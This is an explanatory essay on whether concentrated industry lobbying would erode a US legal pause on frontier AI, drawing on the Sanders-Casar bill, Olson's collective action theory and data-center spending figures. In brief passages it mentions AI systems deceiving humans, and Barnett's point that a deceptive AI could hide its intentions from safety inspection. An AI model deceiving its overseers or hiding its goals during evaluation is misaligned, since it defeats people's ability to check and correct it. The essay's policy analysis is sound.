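# Would Industry Lobbying Wear Down an AI Pause? Concentrated Interests and Diffuse Safety Constituencies

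## What an AI pause would restrict and why it might not last

An AI pause is a binding halt or limit on developing more capable frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. It may last for a fixed time, until certain conditions are met, or indefinitely. Supporters want one because they think developers are making AI more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. As of early December 2026, no country has a general pause in force, but members of the US Congress have introduced bills, public figures have signed statements, and researchers have drafted an international agreement.

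According to a familiar argument in political science, a pause would not last long after becoming law. It would cost a small number of companies and investors a great deal of money, so they would have reason to lobby against it for as long as it was in force. It would protect billions of people, but few of them would gain anything by working to defend it, and most would stop following the subject once the law had passed.

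### What a pause could cover, and for how long

Training, the computation that turns data into a working model, is the most obvious thing to restrict. A law can forbid training runs above a set number of arithmetic operations. It can also limit computing power ("compute") by stopping the construction of data centers, as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would do. A law could also restrict AI research carried out by AI systems, which could lead to "recursive self-improvement", where each system designs a better successor. Or it can allow development but forbid release without official approval. This option is the mildest for developers because they could still use unreleased systems internally, including to speed up their own research.

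A fixed-term pause ends on a set date. A 2023 open letter organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. A conditional pause ends when a condition is met, and the proposed conditions differ enormously in how hard they are to meet. A 2025 statement from the same institute, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), sought a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states halt dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risk. An open-ended pause has neither an end date nor a condition that lifts it automatically.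 The data-center bill comes close to this. It names comprehensive AI legislation as a goal, but the moratorium stays until a new law "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

A fixed-term pause expires unless its supporters win a majority again to renew it, while an open-ended pause stays in force until its opponents win a majority to end it.

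### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most developed proposal to write a pause into US law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

The ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the first threshold slightly lower, at systems that "match or exceed" human performance. The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor"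 traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, to deceive humans, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The pause would cover "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, only companies chartered by the department could develop or sell advanced systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty". The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements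 to ban superintelligence.

The pause would end once the department is operating and has rules in place, without anyone having to certify that AI has become safe. Opponents of a regulation often try to deny resources to the agency that enforces it, but here that would prolong the pause. Companies would do better to help the department open quickly and then press it for lenient rules.

The bill's prospects are poor for now. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules, and noted President Trump's resistance to more oversight. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) shows that it was still only a bill on 19 November. It lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session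 ends in early January 2027. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that targets only recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

Any pause would rest on one or more of three legal instruments.

- **Statute.** The House and the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Repeal takes the same route, though a court can strike a statute down.
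- **Agency rule.** An agency acts under powers that a statute gives it. It publishes a proposal, takes public comment and issues a final text with reasons. The agency can reverse the rule by the same procedure, a court can void it, and Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities with the president's signature.
- **International agreement.** A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, but presidents conclude many agreements without that step. In practice a president can usually withdraw by giving the notice that the agreement requires.

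A hostile administration can do more damage to a rule or a treaty than to a statute. The Sanders-Casar pause would begin by statute, but department rules would end it and govern what followed.

### Who would pay and who would gain

The companies that train frontier models would lose their next products, and perhaps their lead over competitors. Their investors would lose growth they have already paid for, and chip makers, data-center builders and power suppliers would lose orders. Each of these is a concentrated interest, meaning that a few holders each have a large enough stake to make acting on it worthwhile. The group includes more than the few famous laboratories. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, put the price of 10^24 operations at around $1 million in 2023. At that price, a training run at the bill's threshold costs about $10 million, which many companies can afford. The biggest losses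 would still fall on the few that spend billions.

A pause would hurt the public too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, and answers that the bill would not pause all AI. How much a pause would slow medical progress depends on how much that progress relies on the next generation of general models. Patients who would have had a drug two years earlier won't know it, so they won't write to Congress, though a company can make the argument on their behalf.

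The other side consists of everyone an AI catastrophe could harm, including foreigners and people not yet born, who have no vote in US elections. Their interest is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people that acting on it is rarely worthwhile for any one of them. Someone who believes that AI has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing them has a great deal to lose, but their letter or donation makes only a tiny difference, and they are protected whether or not they help defend the pause. This invites free riding (leaving others to provide a shared benefit). A few groups would gain more directly from a pause, such as workers whose jobs AI threatens and foreign developers beyond the reach of US law. Cappelletti describes the prospect of China continuing while the United States slows down as one of the central arguments against sweeping restrictions.

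### The argument in premises

Put formally, the case that lobbying would wear down a pause runs as follows.

1. The AI industry has a large stake in ending a pause, and that stake lasts as long as the pause does.
2. The public's stake in keeping the pause is spread thin, and public attention fades once the pause is law.
3. Policy yields over time to the side that keeps pressing.
4. Therefore lawmakers, regulators or courts weaken or end the pause before it has served its purpose.

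The premise about industry would fail if companies could stay profitable with their existing models, or if enough of them preferred a limit on everyone over a race that none can leave. There are hints that some do prefer a limit. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, and that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. But supporting a bill carries little risk while it has little chance of passing. The same companies' lobbying requests in the third year of a real pause would be much better evidence.

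Evidence against the premise about the public would include organisations with their own staff and money, elections in which AI is the deciding issue, and concern that stays high after a law has passed. Some signs suggest that AI's salience, meaning how much attention it gets rather than which side people favour, is rising. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. But that concern is different from worry about catastrophe, and nobody can yet measure how it would change after a pause became law. Attention to AI also tends to follow events, and a pause that worked would produce fewer of the events that attract it. For example, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) one day after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified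 tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period.

The claim that policy yields to persistence is the most general of the three, and we can test it against history. The evidence against it would be restrictions that survived for years after the public lost interest, while the organised groups they hurt were still fighting them. That opposition matters because a ban that no large industry wants to lift can last for decades without being evidence about lobbying.

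Even if all three premises are true, whether lobbying defeats a pause depends on how quickly it weakens the pause and how long the pause needs to last. A pause meant to last until a new department has written its rules might be needed for only two or three years, so erosion over a decade would hardly matter. A pause meant to last until scientists agree that superintelligence is controllable could need political support for a generation.

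### The opposite worry: a pause that never ends

Barnett fears instead that a pause could last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written in 2023, Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions with no predictable expiry date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would be substantially worse than a brief one, and probably harmful on balance.

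The essay describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done with human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Or they could regulate so strictly that the rules amount to a ban. Barnett's example is nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

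Barnett also gives reasons why a pause might be extended by default. If the law requires developers to prove that a system is safe, they may fail for decades, since a deceptive AI could hide its intentions even under close inspection. Lifting the pause would also become more frightening over time, because computing power would accumulate while training was stopped (a "compute overhang") and capabilities might jump almost overnight when training resumed. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could also come to support the pause.

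The essay's historical examples are mixed. Scientists' voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, both ended fairly soon. The 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and bans on cloning and on editing the human germline persist. But these are a few selected examples, and most of the lasting restrictions did not hurt a powerful group. Few companies had much money at stake in human cloning, and the 1963 treaty let weapons laboratories keep testing underground. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a stronger counterexample to the argument that lobbying erodes restrictions, because large utilities owned the reactors and still lost. They faced an anti-nuclear movement that had been organising since the 1970s and had the support of a political party.

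Barnett's worry applies most to a pause with conditions such as scientific consensus or proof of safety. The Sanders-Casar pause requires only a department and its rules, so the more likely danger there is the third route, in which the department grants no charters.

Barnett doubts, however, that any country could maintain a pause for many decades without global enforcement. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. Any country that broke the pause could also become immensely rich. On this view, a pause could survive lobbying in Washington and still fail because of cheaper computing and foreign competition.

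### Erosion and justified easing

A pause that ends early has not necessarily failed. Researchers may have found reliable ways to control advanced systems or learned that they had overestimated the danger. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended once scientists had worked out safety guidelines to replace it, which is roughly what a pause is for. Erosion, in contrast, occurs when pressure from those who lose out under a pause loosens it while the risk remains and the pause is still working.

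The rule may also be badly drafted, and critics already say this about the Sanders-Casar bill. Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen points out that a "precursor" trait is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that a single listed trait makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. Read literally, the bill would outlaw systems already in use, which is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that it would not pause all AI. If Congress passed that text and later narrowed it, the change would benefit the companies but might also fix a drafting error.

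Opposition can also be sincere. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, and he wants a federal AI agency. An executive may sincerely share his view, or believe that a pause would cause deaths by delaying medicine, and also stand to make a fortune if the pause ends.

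To judge whether a change is erosion, it is therefore more useful to compare it with the purpose of the pause and with what people have learned about the risk since the pause began than to look at the motive behind it. It would be erosion if Congress lifted the Sanders-Casar pause before the department existed, with no new evidence about safety. Erosion would be less visible if the department opened on schedule but adopted rules the companies had drafted for themselves, because the pause would end as the statute provides even though the danger had not changed.

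## Why small groups organise better than large ones

The prediction that companies would keep fighting a pause while the public stopped defending it draws most on the work of the economist Mancur Olson. Many social scientists before him assumed that people with a common interest act together to further it, much as one person acts on a private interest. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that this does not follow, even if the group's members are all rational and agree on what they want, because each does better by free riding on the rest.

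Like the public, the companies have a free-rider problem, since those that never hired a lobbyist could also resume training if Congress repealed a pause. But free riding harms large groups far more than small ones.

### When it pays to contribute

Suppose a benefit is worth V to a whole group, and one member's share of it is the fraction F. If the benefit costs C and nobody else will pay, that member gains by paying for it alone only when F × V is greater than C. If members share the benefit equally, it has to be worth more than five times its cost before anyone in a group of five will buy it alone, and more than 250 million times its cost in a group of 250 million.

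Most benefits can be provided in different amounts, so Olson also works out how much a member will buy. A member keeps paying until the last dollar spent brings that member a dollar of benefit, but the group would do better if spending continued until the last dollar brought all its members together a dollar. If T is the amount of the benefit, V its value to the group, C its cost and F the member's share of the value, the member stops where F × dV/dT = dC/dT, and the group's best stopping point is where dV/dT = dC/dT. A company with a quarter of an industry's stake therefore stops lobbying once another dollar would bring the industry less than four dollars. Even small groups buy too little, and very large ones usually buy nothing.

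Lobbying buys a better chance of winning, not a certain result, so in politics the rule needs one more term. A member contributes only if

*the member's gain × the change in the odds of success > the cost of contributing.*

A hypothetical company stands to gain $200 billion if a pause ends. Raising the odds of that by one percentage point is worth $2 billion to the company in expectation, so it would spend $50 million to do it. It would still break even if the $50 million raised the odds by only a fortieth of a percentage point.

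A citizen to whom the pause is worth $1,000 might consider giving $20 to a group that defends it. If the gift has a one in ten million chance of changing the outcome, the citizen's expected gain is a hundredth of a cent, and the gift costs 200,000 times that. Even those odds are generous, because at the company's price of $50 million per percentage point, $20 buys a chance of one in 250 million.

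Yet 250 million such citizens together have $250 billion at stake, more than the company does. If one in a hundred of them gave $20, they would match its $50 million. Each of them can know this and still be better off keeping the money, because one person's gift doesn't change whether the others give.

Elhauge explains in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?* (1991) that a group's size depends on how many separate decision-makers it has. A company with a million shareholders counts as one member, since its managers can commit its money without asking the shareholders. The shareholders can't free ride on its lobbying because the company pays for that before any profit reaches them. Citizens have no equivalent manager except the government, which both sides are lobbying.

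A large group also has to find its members, bargain over who pays what, and set up an organisation before it gets anything. Olson supports the general point with studies of committees. In one bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that took none averaged 14. This is decent evidence that small committees get more done, but a contest between a company and a whole country is very different.

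### Olson's exceptions

Many large groups do organise. Olson argues that they do so by giving each member a private reason to take part, which he calls a selective incentive. This can be a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who do not, and it must be worth more to a member than that member's share of the cost. A union may require everyone in a workplace to pay dues, or a professional association may sell its members cheap insurance. Lobbying is then a by-product of the group's other activities. The citizen in the example might well pay $20 to a union that defends the pause if membership also brought help in a dispute with an employer.

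Elhauge reports the objection that an organisation which adds the cost of lobbying to its prices should lose members to a rival that sells the same services and does not lobby. Olson answers that some organisations have an advantage over such rivals, often granted by government, and keep lobbying partly to protect it. A group formed only to prevent an AI catastrophe would start with no such advantage, and probably with no other services to sell.

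The other exception is what Olson calls a "privileged" group, in which at least one member gains enough to pay for everything. The AI industry in the example qualifies because the company with $200 billion at stake would act alone. A start-up with $1 billion at stake would then gain an expected $10 million from the percentage point its larger competitor paid for, without paying anything itself. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

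Small companies still have some reason to join. George Stigler, another economist, preferred the term "cheap rider" to "free rider", Elhauge notes, because those who stay out still lose something. Their absence makes success a little less likely, and they let others decide what to ask for. A start-up that wants an exemption for small training runs can't rely on a large company to request it.

If no company had enough at stake to act alone, the industry might be what Olson calls an "intermediate" group. Such a group is small enough that members notice when one of them stops contributing, and each may keep contributing for fear that the others would stop too. Olson thinks such a group may or may not manage to act together.

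The public could also become a privileged group if it included a donor who valued the pause at $10 billion. Raising the pause's chance of surviving by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to that donor, who would therefore pay $50 million for it. But the donor would stop spending long before the company did, once another dollar improved the chance of success by less than one in 10 billion. The company would continue until the improvement fell below one in 200 billion.

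### Which kind of politics a pause belongs to

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether the interests at stake were concentrated or diffuse. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to see how regulation worked in practice, according to Contemporary Thinkers' web page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the 1980 book that came out of the project. He suspected that regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator towards its own interests, was too simple an account. His alternative has four types of politics, listed here with examples from den Hertog's *General Theories of Regulation* (1998).

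| Type of politics | Costs | Benefits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Antimonopoly laws |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Labor laws, railway regulation |
| Client | Diffuse | Concentrated | Professional licensing, subsidies to companies |
| Entrepreneurial | Concentrated | Diffuse | Environmental protection, product safety |

Passing an AI pause would be entrepreneurial politics. The entrepreneur is a politician or campaigner who rouses a public that would not organise by itself, as Ralph Nader did for consumers and as Sanders and Casar are trying to do now. The many existing laws of this type are evidence that concentrated interests do not always win.

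Repealing a pause, however, would be client politics, because the benefits would go to a few companies while everyone else bore the added risk. A pause could therefore become law when conditions favour policy entrepreneurs, then face years of client politics. Its survival would depend partly on whether anyone still found it worthwhile to champion it, and politicians usually get more credit for passing a law than for defending it.

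The classification also depends on facts that nobody has yet. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong (1982) relays the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often no one knows beforehand how costs and benefits will be distributed. If people who use AI every day came to miss the better models a pause was delaying, its costs would be diffuse, like its benefits, and its politics would be majoritarian. If workers came to see the pause as protection for their jobs, some of its benefits would be concentrated, and the companies would face an organised opponent. This second change would do more to sustain a pause than a general rise in public sympathy.

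The evidence behind Wilson's scheme is not strong. DeLong found the book's nine case studies well written but too unsystematic to persuade a reader not already inclined to agree. Wilson himself thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as helpful as a single explanation of disease.

### Why costlier restrictions meet more resistance

Wilson's table can put a cheap restriction and a ruinous one in the same category. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, by the economist Gary Becker (1983), presents a model in which the size of the cost matters. In the model, groups spend resources on political pressure, some to win a subsidy and others to avoid paying for it. A group's influence depends on how efficiently it produces pressure, including how well it controls free riding.

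Moving money from one group to another also wastes some of it, for instance because a tax discourages work. As this waste, which economists call a deadweight cost, rises, the winners receive less for each dollar the losers give up, so they have less reason to press for more. The losers save more for each dollar the winners would forgo, so they press back harder. Waste therefore limits how much even a powerful group can take.

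Becker's model of taxes and subsidies can apply to a pause if we treat the companies as the taxpayers and the protected public as the recipients of the subsidy. Suppose a mild restriction costs companies $60 billion and gives the public protection worth $50 billion, while a harsher one costs $200 billion and gives protection worth $55 billion. Companies would gain more than three times as much by removing the harsher restriction as by removing the mild one, but the public would lose only 10% more. On this reasoning, a ban on releasing new systems would meet less resistance than a halt to all training.

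Resistance should also grow if the pause becomes more expensive over time. Den Hertog lists rising deadweight costs among the explanations for the wave of deregulation in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By then, companies had developed substitutes for regulated products and found costly ways around the rules. Under an AI pause, cheaper computing and better algorithms would keep raising the value of what the law forbade.

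Supporters of a pause can take some hope from the model. If AI developers are endangering everyone else, a pause may prevent more loss than it causes. Den Hertog explains that in Becker's model, regulation is more likely when the winners gain more than the losers lose. If the public's protection were worth $1 trillion, it would be worth five times the $200 billion loss to companies. But members of the public would still have to apply political pressure to get that protection, and they have the same reasons to free ride as before.

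Becker also expects successful groups to be small compared with the group that pays. Den Hertog observes that governments tend to subsidise farmers where they are few, at the expense of a large population that hardly notices the cost, and to tax them heavily where they are many. A pause would impose large costs on a few companies to benefit a large population, which is the arrangement least likely to succeed under Becker's model.

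According to den Hertog, nobody can use this approach to predict which groups will be most effective. He makes the same criticism of Stigler's related theory that industries generally get the regulation they want. Both theories also leave little room for voters, legislators and officials with aims of their own.

We also can't use the model to tell whether a pause has been eroded or justifiably eased. As Elhauge argues, we can't call a group's influence excessive without first deciding what the right policy would have been.

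### Diffuse interests that win anyway

Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, argues that diffuse interests win quite often, and that their main obstacle is legitimacy rather than organisation, as followers of Olson believe. A group has to convince legislators that its aims deserve more respect than the industry's. It does so by joining officials, activists and sometimes parts of industry in a "legitimacy coalition", built around a story of protecting people from harm or giving them access to goods. Trumbull concludes from cases in several countries and industries that business had less power over European farm policy and American drug policy than people commonly think.

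A diffuse group's weakness can even help it. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) quotes a book review by Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, who notes that the public trusts diffuse groups more because they seem less self-interested. Ideology can move people to act where money would not, and diffuse groups can gain strength by allying with concentrated ones, as consumers do when they side with exporters against trade barriers. Officials can also act for people who have never organised. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, started a federal pension program before retirees thought of themselves as a political group. Similarly, a determined official might defend an AI pause for years without a mass movement behind it.

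American deregulation also supports Trumbull's argument. In a study that den Hertog summarises, Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk found that agencies had favoured diffuse interests over the industries they regulated. They attributed this to the intellectual climate and to pressure from the president, Congress and the courts. Road freight is especially hard to reconcile with theories in which organised interests win. Haulage companies were profiting under the old rules and their employees also had much to lose, but deregulation went ahead.

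These selected cases are good evidence that concentrated interests can lose, but not of how often they do. They also give only limited reassurance about a pause. An official who defends a pause may leave at the next election, while the companies will still be there. The companies can also make a legitimate case about curing disease or staying ahead of China. And some apparent victories over industry suited part of the industry. Den Hertog points out that safety and environmental rules can help companies that already comply, by putting smaller or newer competitors at a disadvantage. A pause that stopped every frontier developer would give those developers less reason to defend it.

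### People who care about others

The citizen in the example counts only their own $1,000. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), by Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, showed how much the calculation changes if people also care a little about everyone else. Voting looks pointless to a selfish person because one vote so rarely decides an election. A larger electorate lowers the chance of casting the deciding vote but raises the number of people who benefit from a better result. These two effects roughly cancel out, so a person who cares about others has about as much reason to vote in a large country as in a small one.

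The calculation changes if the citizen also cares about other people. Suppose they value a dollar of benefit to a stranger at a tenth of a cent. The pause is worth $250 billion to the 250 million citizens together, so the citizen values that combined gain at $250 million. A one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $25, which is more than the $20 gift costs. If the chance were only one in 250 million, the citizen would have to value a stranger's dollar at two cents, which is still well within the range of ordinary kindness.

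Olson accepted that a group of altruists might act in its common interest, but thought this rarely mattered in practice. He wrote mainly about economic groups, such as unions and farm lobbies, and said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious ones. People who want to prevent a catastrophe for everyone, including those not yet born, resemble a charity more than a farm lobby. His theory therefore explains the companies' behaviour better than it explains the behaviour of their most committed opponents.

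Still, the altruist's calculation also supports giving to many causes other than a pause, and $20 can go to only one of them. Someone who believes that faster AI progress would save lives can multiply by the same 250 million people and give the money to opponents of a pause.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan also found a mechanism that keeps turnout from collapsing. When fewer people vote, each vote is more likely to decide the result, which gives some people who had stopped voting a reason to return. Defenders of a pause might likewise return as their numbers fell, but only if they knew they were needed.

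Voters learn the date of an election without trying, but to defend a pause in its third year they have to find out that a committee is about to amend it, judge whether the amendment matters, and work out whom to contact. Elhauge describes the information costs of group politics as severe, and for a small donor they may well exceed the donation. If the citizen spends time worth $100 on top of the $20 gift, at odds of one in 250 million they would have to value a stranger's dollar at 12 cents to justify the effort. The company already pays people to follow the committee, and their salaries are tiny compared with $200 billion.

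## Data-center investment as a motive for lobbying

Amazon alone expects to spend more than $200 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other capital projects. Investment on this scale gives a company an obvious reason to lobby against a pause. The strength of that motive depends on what the pause forbids and how quickly the equipment loses its value. Protecting that investment may also matter less to companies than the profits they expect from systems they have not built yet.

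### What companies have spent and promised

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, totals five companies' planned capital spending for the year at as much as $828 billion. Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for up to $88 billion. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. Morgan Stanley, which also counts smaller AI cloud providers and leased data centers, estimates about $980 billion for 2026 and $1.58 trillion for 2027, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed*.

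The companies have also signed long-term contracts. In October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Leases that have not started yet, some for 30 years, make up $1.3 trillion, and orders for equipment, energy and other things make up $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year earlier. The total includes some spending unrelated to data centers, such as Alphabet's content deals, but leaves out existing debt and leases already running, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*).

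Many other businesses depend on this spending. Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to receive nearly $700 billion of it in 2027, and ties 91.7% of Nvidia's revenue that year to demand for AI infrastructure. The figure is 90% for Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, and 81% for the chip designer Broadcom. GE Vernova has sold all the gas turbines it can make until 2029, and data centers account for about a third of its order pipeline, according to Zhang's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”*. Utilities that build power plants and lines for data centers need those customers to stay long enough to cover the cost. Lenders have bought about $255 billion of unsecured bonds from the big cloud companies this year. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed through the long contracts under which they rent much of their computing, and through the products they hope to sell.

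Millions of savers bear some of the risk through pension funds and index funds, because a handful of technology companies make up an outsized share of the S&P 500. A crash could cost a saver thousands of dollars, but savers' interest in avoiding one is as diffuse as the public's interest in safety. They would have to rely on governments' own fear of losing AI investment.

### Sunk costs and quasi-rents

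The largest technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July, according to *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026). Ending a pause would not bring that money back, so the spending is not in itself a reason to lobby. But a company can still win or lose the quasi-rent, which is what an asset already built can earn above its running costs.

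Suppose a data center would earn $3 billion a year above its running costs without a pause and $2 billion with one. Its owner would gain $1 billion a year from repeal, whether the site had cost $10 billion or $20 billion to build. If the pause left its earnings at $3 billion, the owner would have no financial reason to lobby over this site. Executives don't always reason this way, and someone who approved a $20 billion project may want to see it vindicated.

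Companies also owe rent and interest with or without a pause, but these payments make a fall in earnings more dangerous. When Morgan Stanley modelled the cloud companies borrowing more, the combined earnings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from about 31 to 12 times their interest payments, and those of Oracle and SpaceX fell from 4 to 1.8 times. If a pause then halved all six companies' earnings, Oracle and SpaceX together could no longer cover their interest, while the other four would still earn six times theirs. The companies with the most debt relative to their earnings, rather than those with the most data centers, might therefore be the most desperate to end a pause.

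Sunk costs also affect who keeps the gains from lobbying. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, try to explain why governments give so much protection to declining industries such as steel, textiles and footwear. In a growing industry, government help raises profits, which attracts new companies that compete the profits away. In a declining industry, newcomers stay out because profits are too low to repay the cost of entering. The existing companies keep the gains, so they lobby harder. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe related work on US data in which falling demand was associated with more lobbying only where sunk costs were high, though this result appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

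A pause could put AI companies in a similar position. If it pushed earnings too low to justify new data centers, a concession such as a higher limit on training would benefit only companies that already had them. Those companies might then lobby harder for concessions than for full repeal, because repeal would bring competitors back. But AI is not a declining industry, and newcomers may struggle to enter even in a boom. Morgan Stanley projects that US data centers will be short of a third of the power they need through 2028.

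### Banning training or capping all compute

If training were banned, data centers could still run existing models for paying customers. Owners could switch chips from training to this work and might earn more for a while, since a training run earns nothing until the model goes on sale. But the extra supply would push down the price of computing, and customers might lose interest in aging models or move to better foreign ones.

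In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control the pace of frontier development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3% on 14 September, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) argues that investors were starting to distinguish companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. One day of trading after a call for voluntary restraint is weak evidence of how investors would react to a law, but it suggests that a training ban would worry chip makers more than cloud companies.

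A moratorium on construction, like the one Sanders proposed in March, would also hurt chip makers and builders most. It could make existing data centers more valuable, because nobody could build competing ones. Cloud companies would lose only if they had promised customers capacity they hadn't yet built.

A cap on all AI computing would do the most damage to existing sites. If a data center could run only half its chips, it would lose roughly half its revenue and still owe all its rent and interest. Supporters of a pause who want fewer powerful opponents would therefore do better to restrict training and leave existing services alone. But the chips would stay in working order, available to anyone who wanted to break the ban or resume training the day it ended.

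### Asset owners who fight for survival

Climate policy is a closer parallel to an AI pause than trade protection is, because it could make whole classes of assets worthless. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, argue that scholars have paid too much attention to free riding between countries and too little to the owners of these assets. Climate policy reduces the value of oil fields and coal plants, while climate change reduces the value of coastal property and fisheries. Each group of owners tries to protect its own assets at the other's expense. When an asset is central to its owner and could lose all its value, the conflict becomes what they call "existential politics", and the owner will fight a policy even if society would gain from it overall.

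How hard owners fight also depends on whether they can leave the industry. Saudi Arabia could not leave oil without a huge loss, but an investment fund can sell its oil shares. Colgan and colleagues assume that owners' political power grows with the value of their assets. On that assumption, a policy that lasts long enough to shrink that value also weakens its opponents. Some opponents may also change sides, as some carmakers did once they hoped to profit from electric cars.

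Part of this carries over to AI. A developer whose only business is selling access to the best model could be ruined if cheaper competitors caught up while a pause kept it from improving that model. A chip maker could lose most of its sales if companies stopped building data centers. But unlike a coal mine, which can only produce coal, a data center can switch from training new models to running old ones. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year and sells many other products, so a pause would not threaten its survival. For the same reason, a pause would do little to weaken the richest companies opposing it. A coal company loses influence as it shrinks, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon could afford to lobby for decades.

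Asset owners with a reason to lobby for a pause are harder to find than those with a reason to lobby against one. Climate change does a little more damage each year, and insurers and investors notice the losses. In 2017, institutional investors holding $22 trillion of assets wrote to the G20 in support of the Paris Agreement. An AI catastrophe might arrive without smaller losses beforehand. It would also destroy everybody's assets, including the data centers, so no group of owners has a special reason to prevent it. The closest equivalent to coastal property threatened by climate change may be the skills and businesses that ordinary progress in AI makes obsolete.

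Colgan and colleagues illustrate their theory with examples instead of testing it on data, and they call the balance of assets only a first approximation. Norway, for instance, is rich in oil but relatively favourable to climate policy.

### How quickly the equipment loses value

Data-center equipment wears out much faster than an oil field runs dry. In a hypothetical $10 billion site, 60% of the money goes to chips that last five years and 40% to buildings and power equipment that last twenty. If each part loses the same amount of value every year, the owner's accounts would show the following, in billions of dollars.

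| Years after opening | Chips | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

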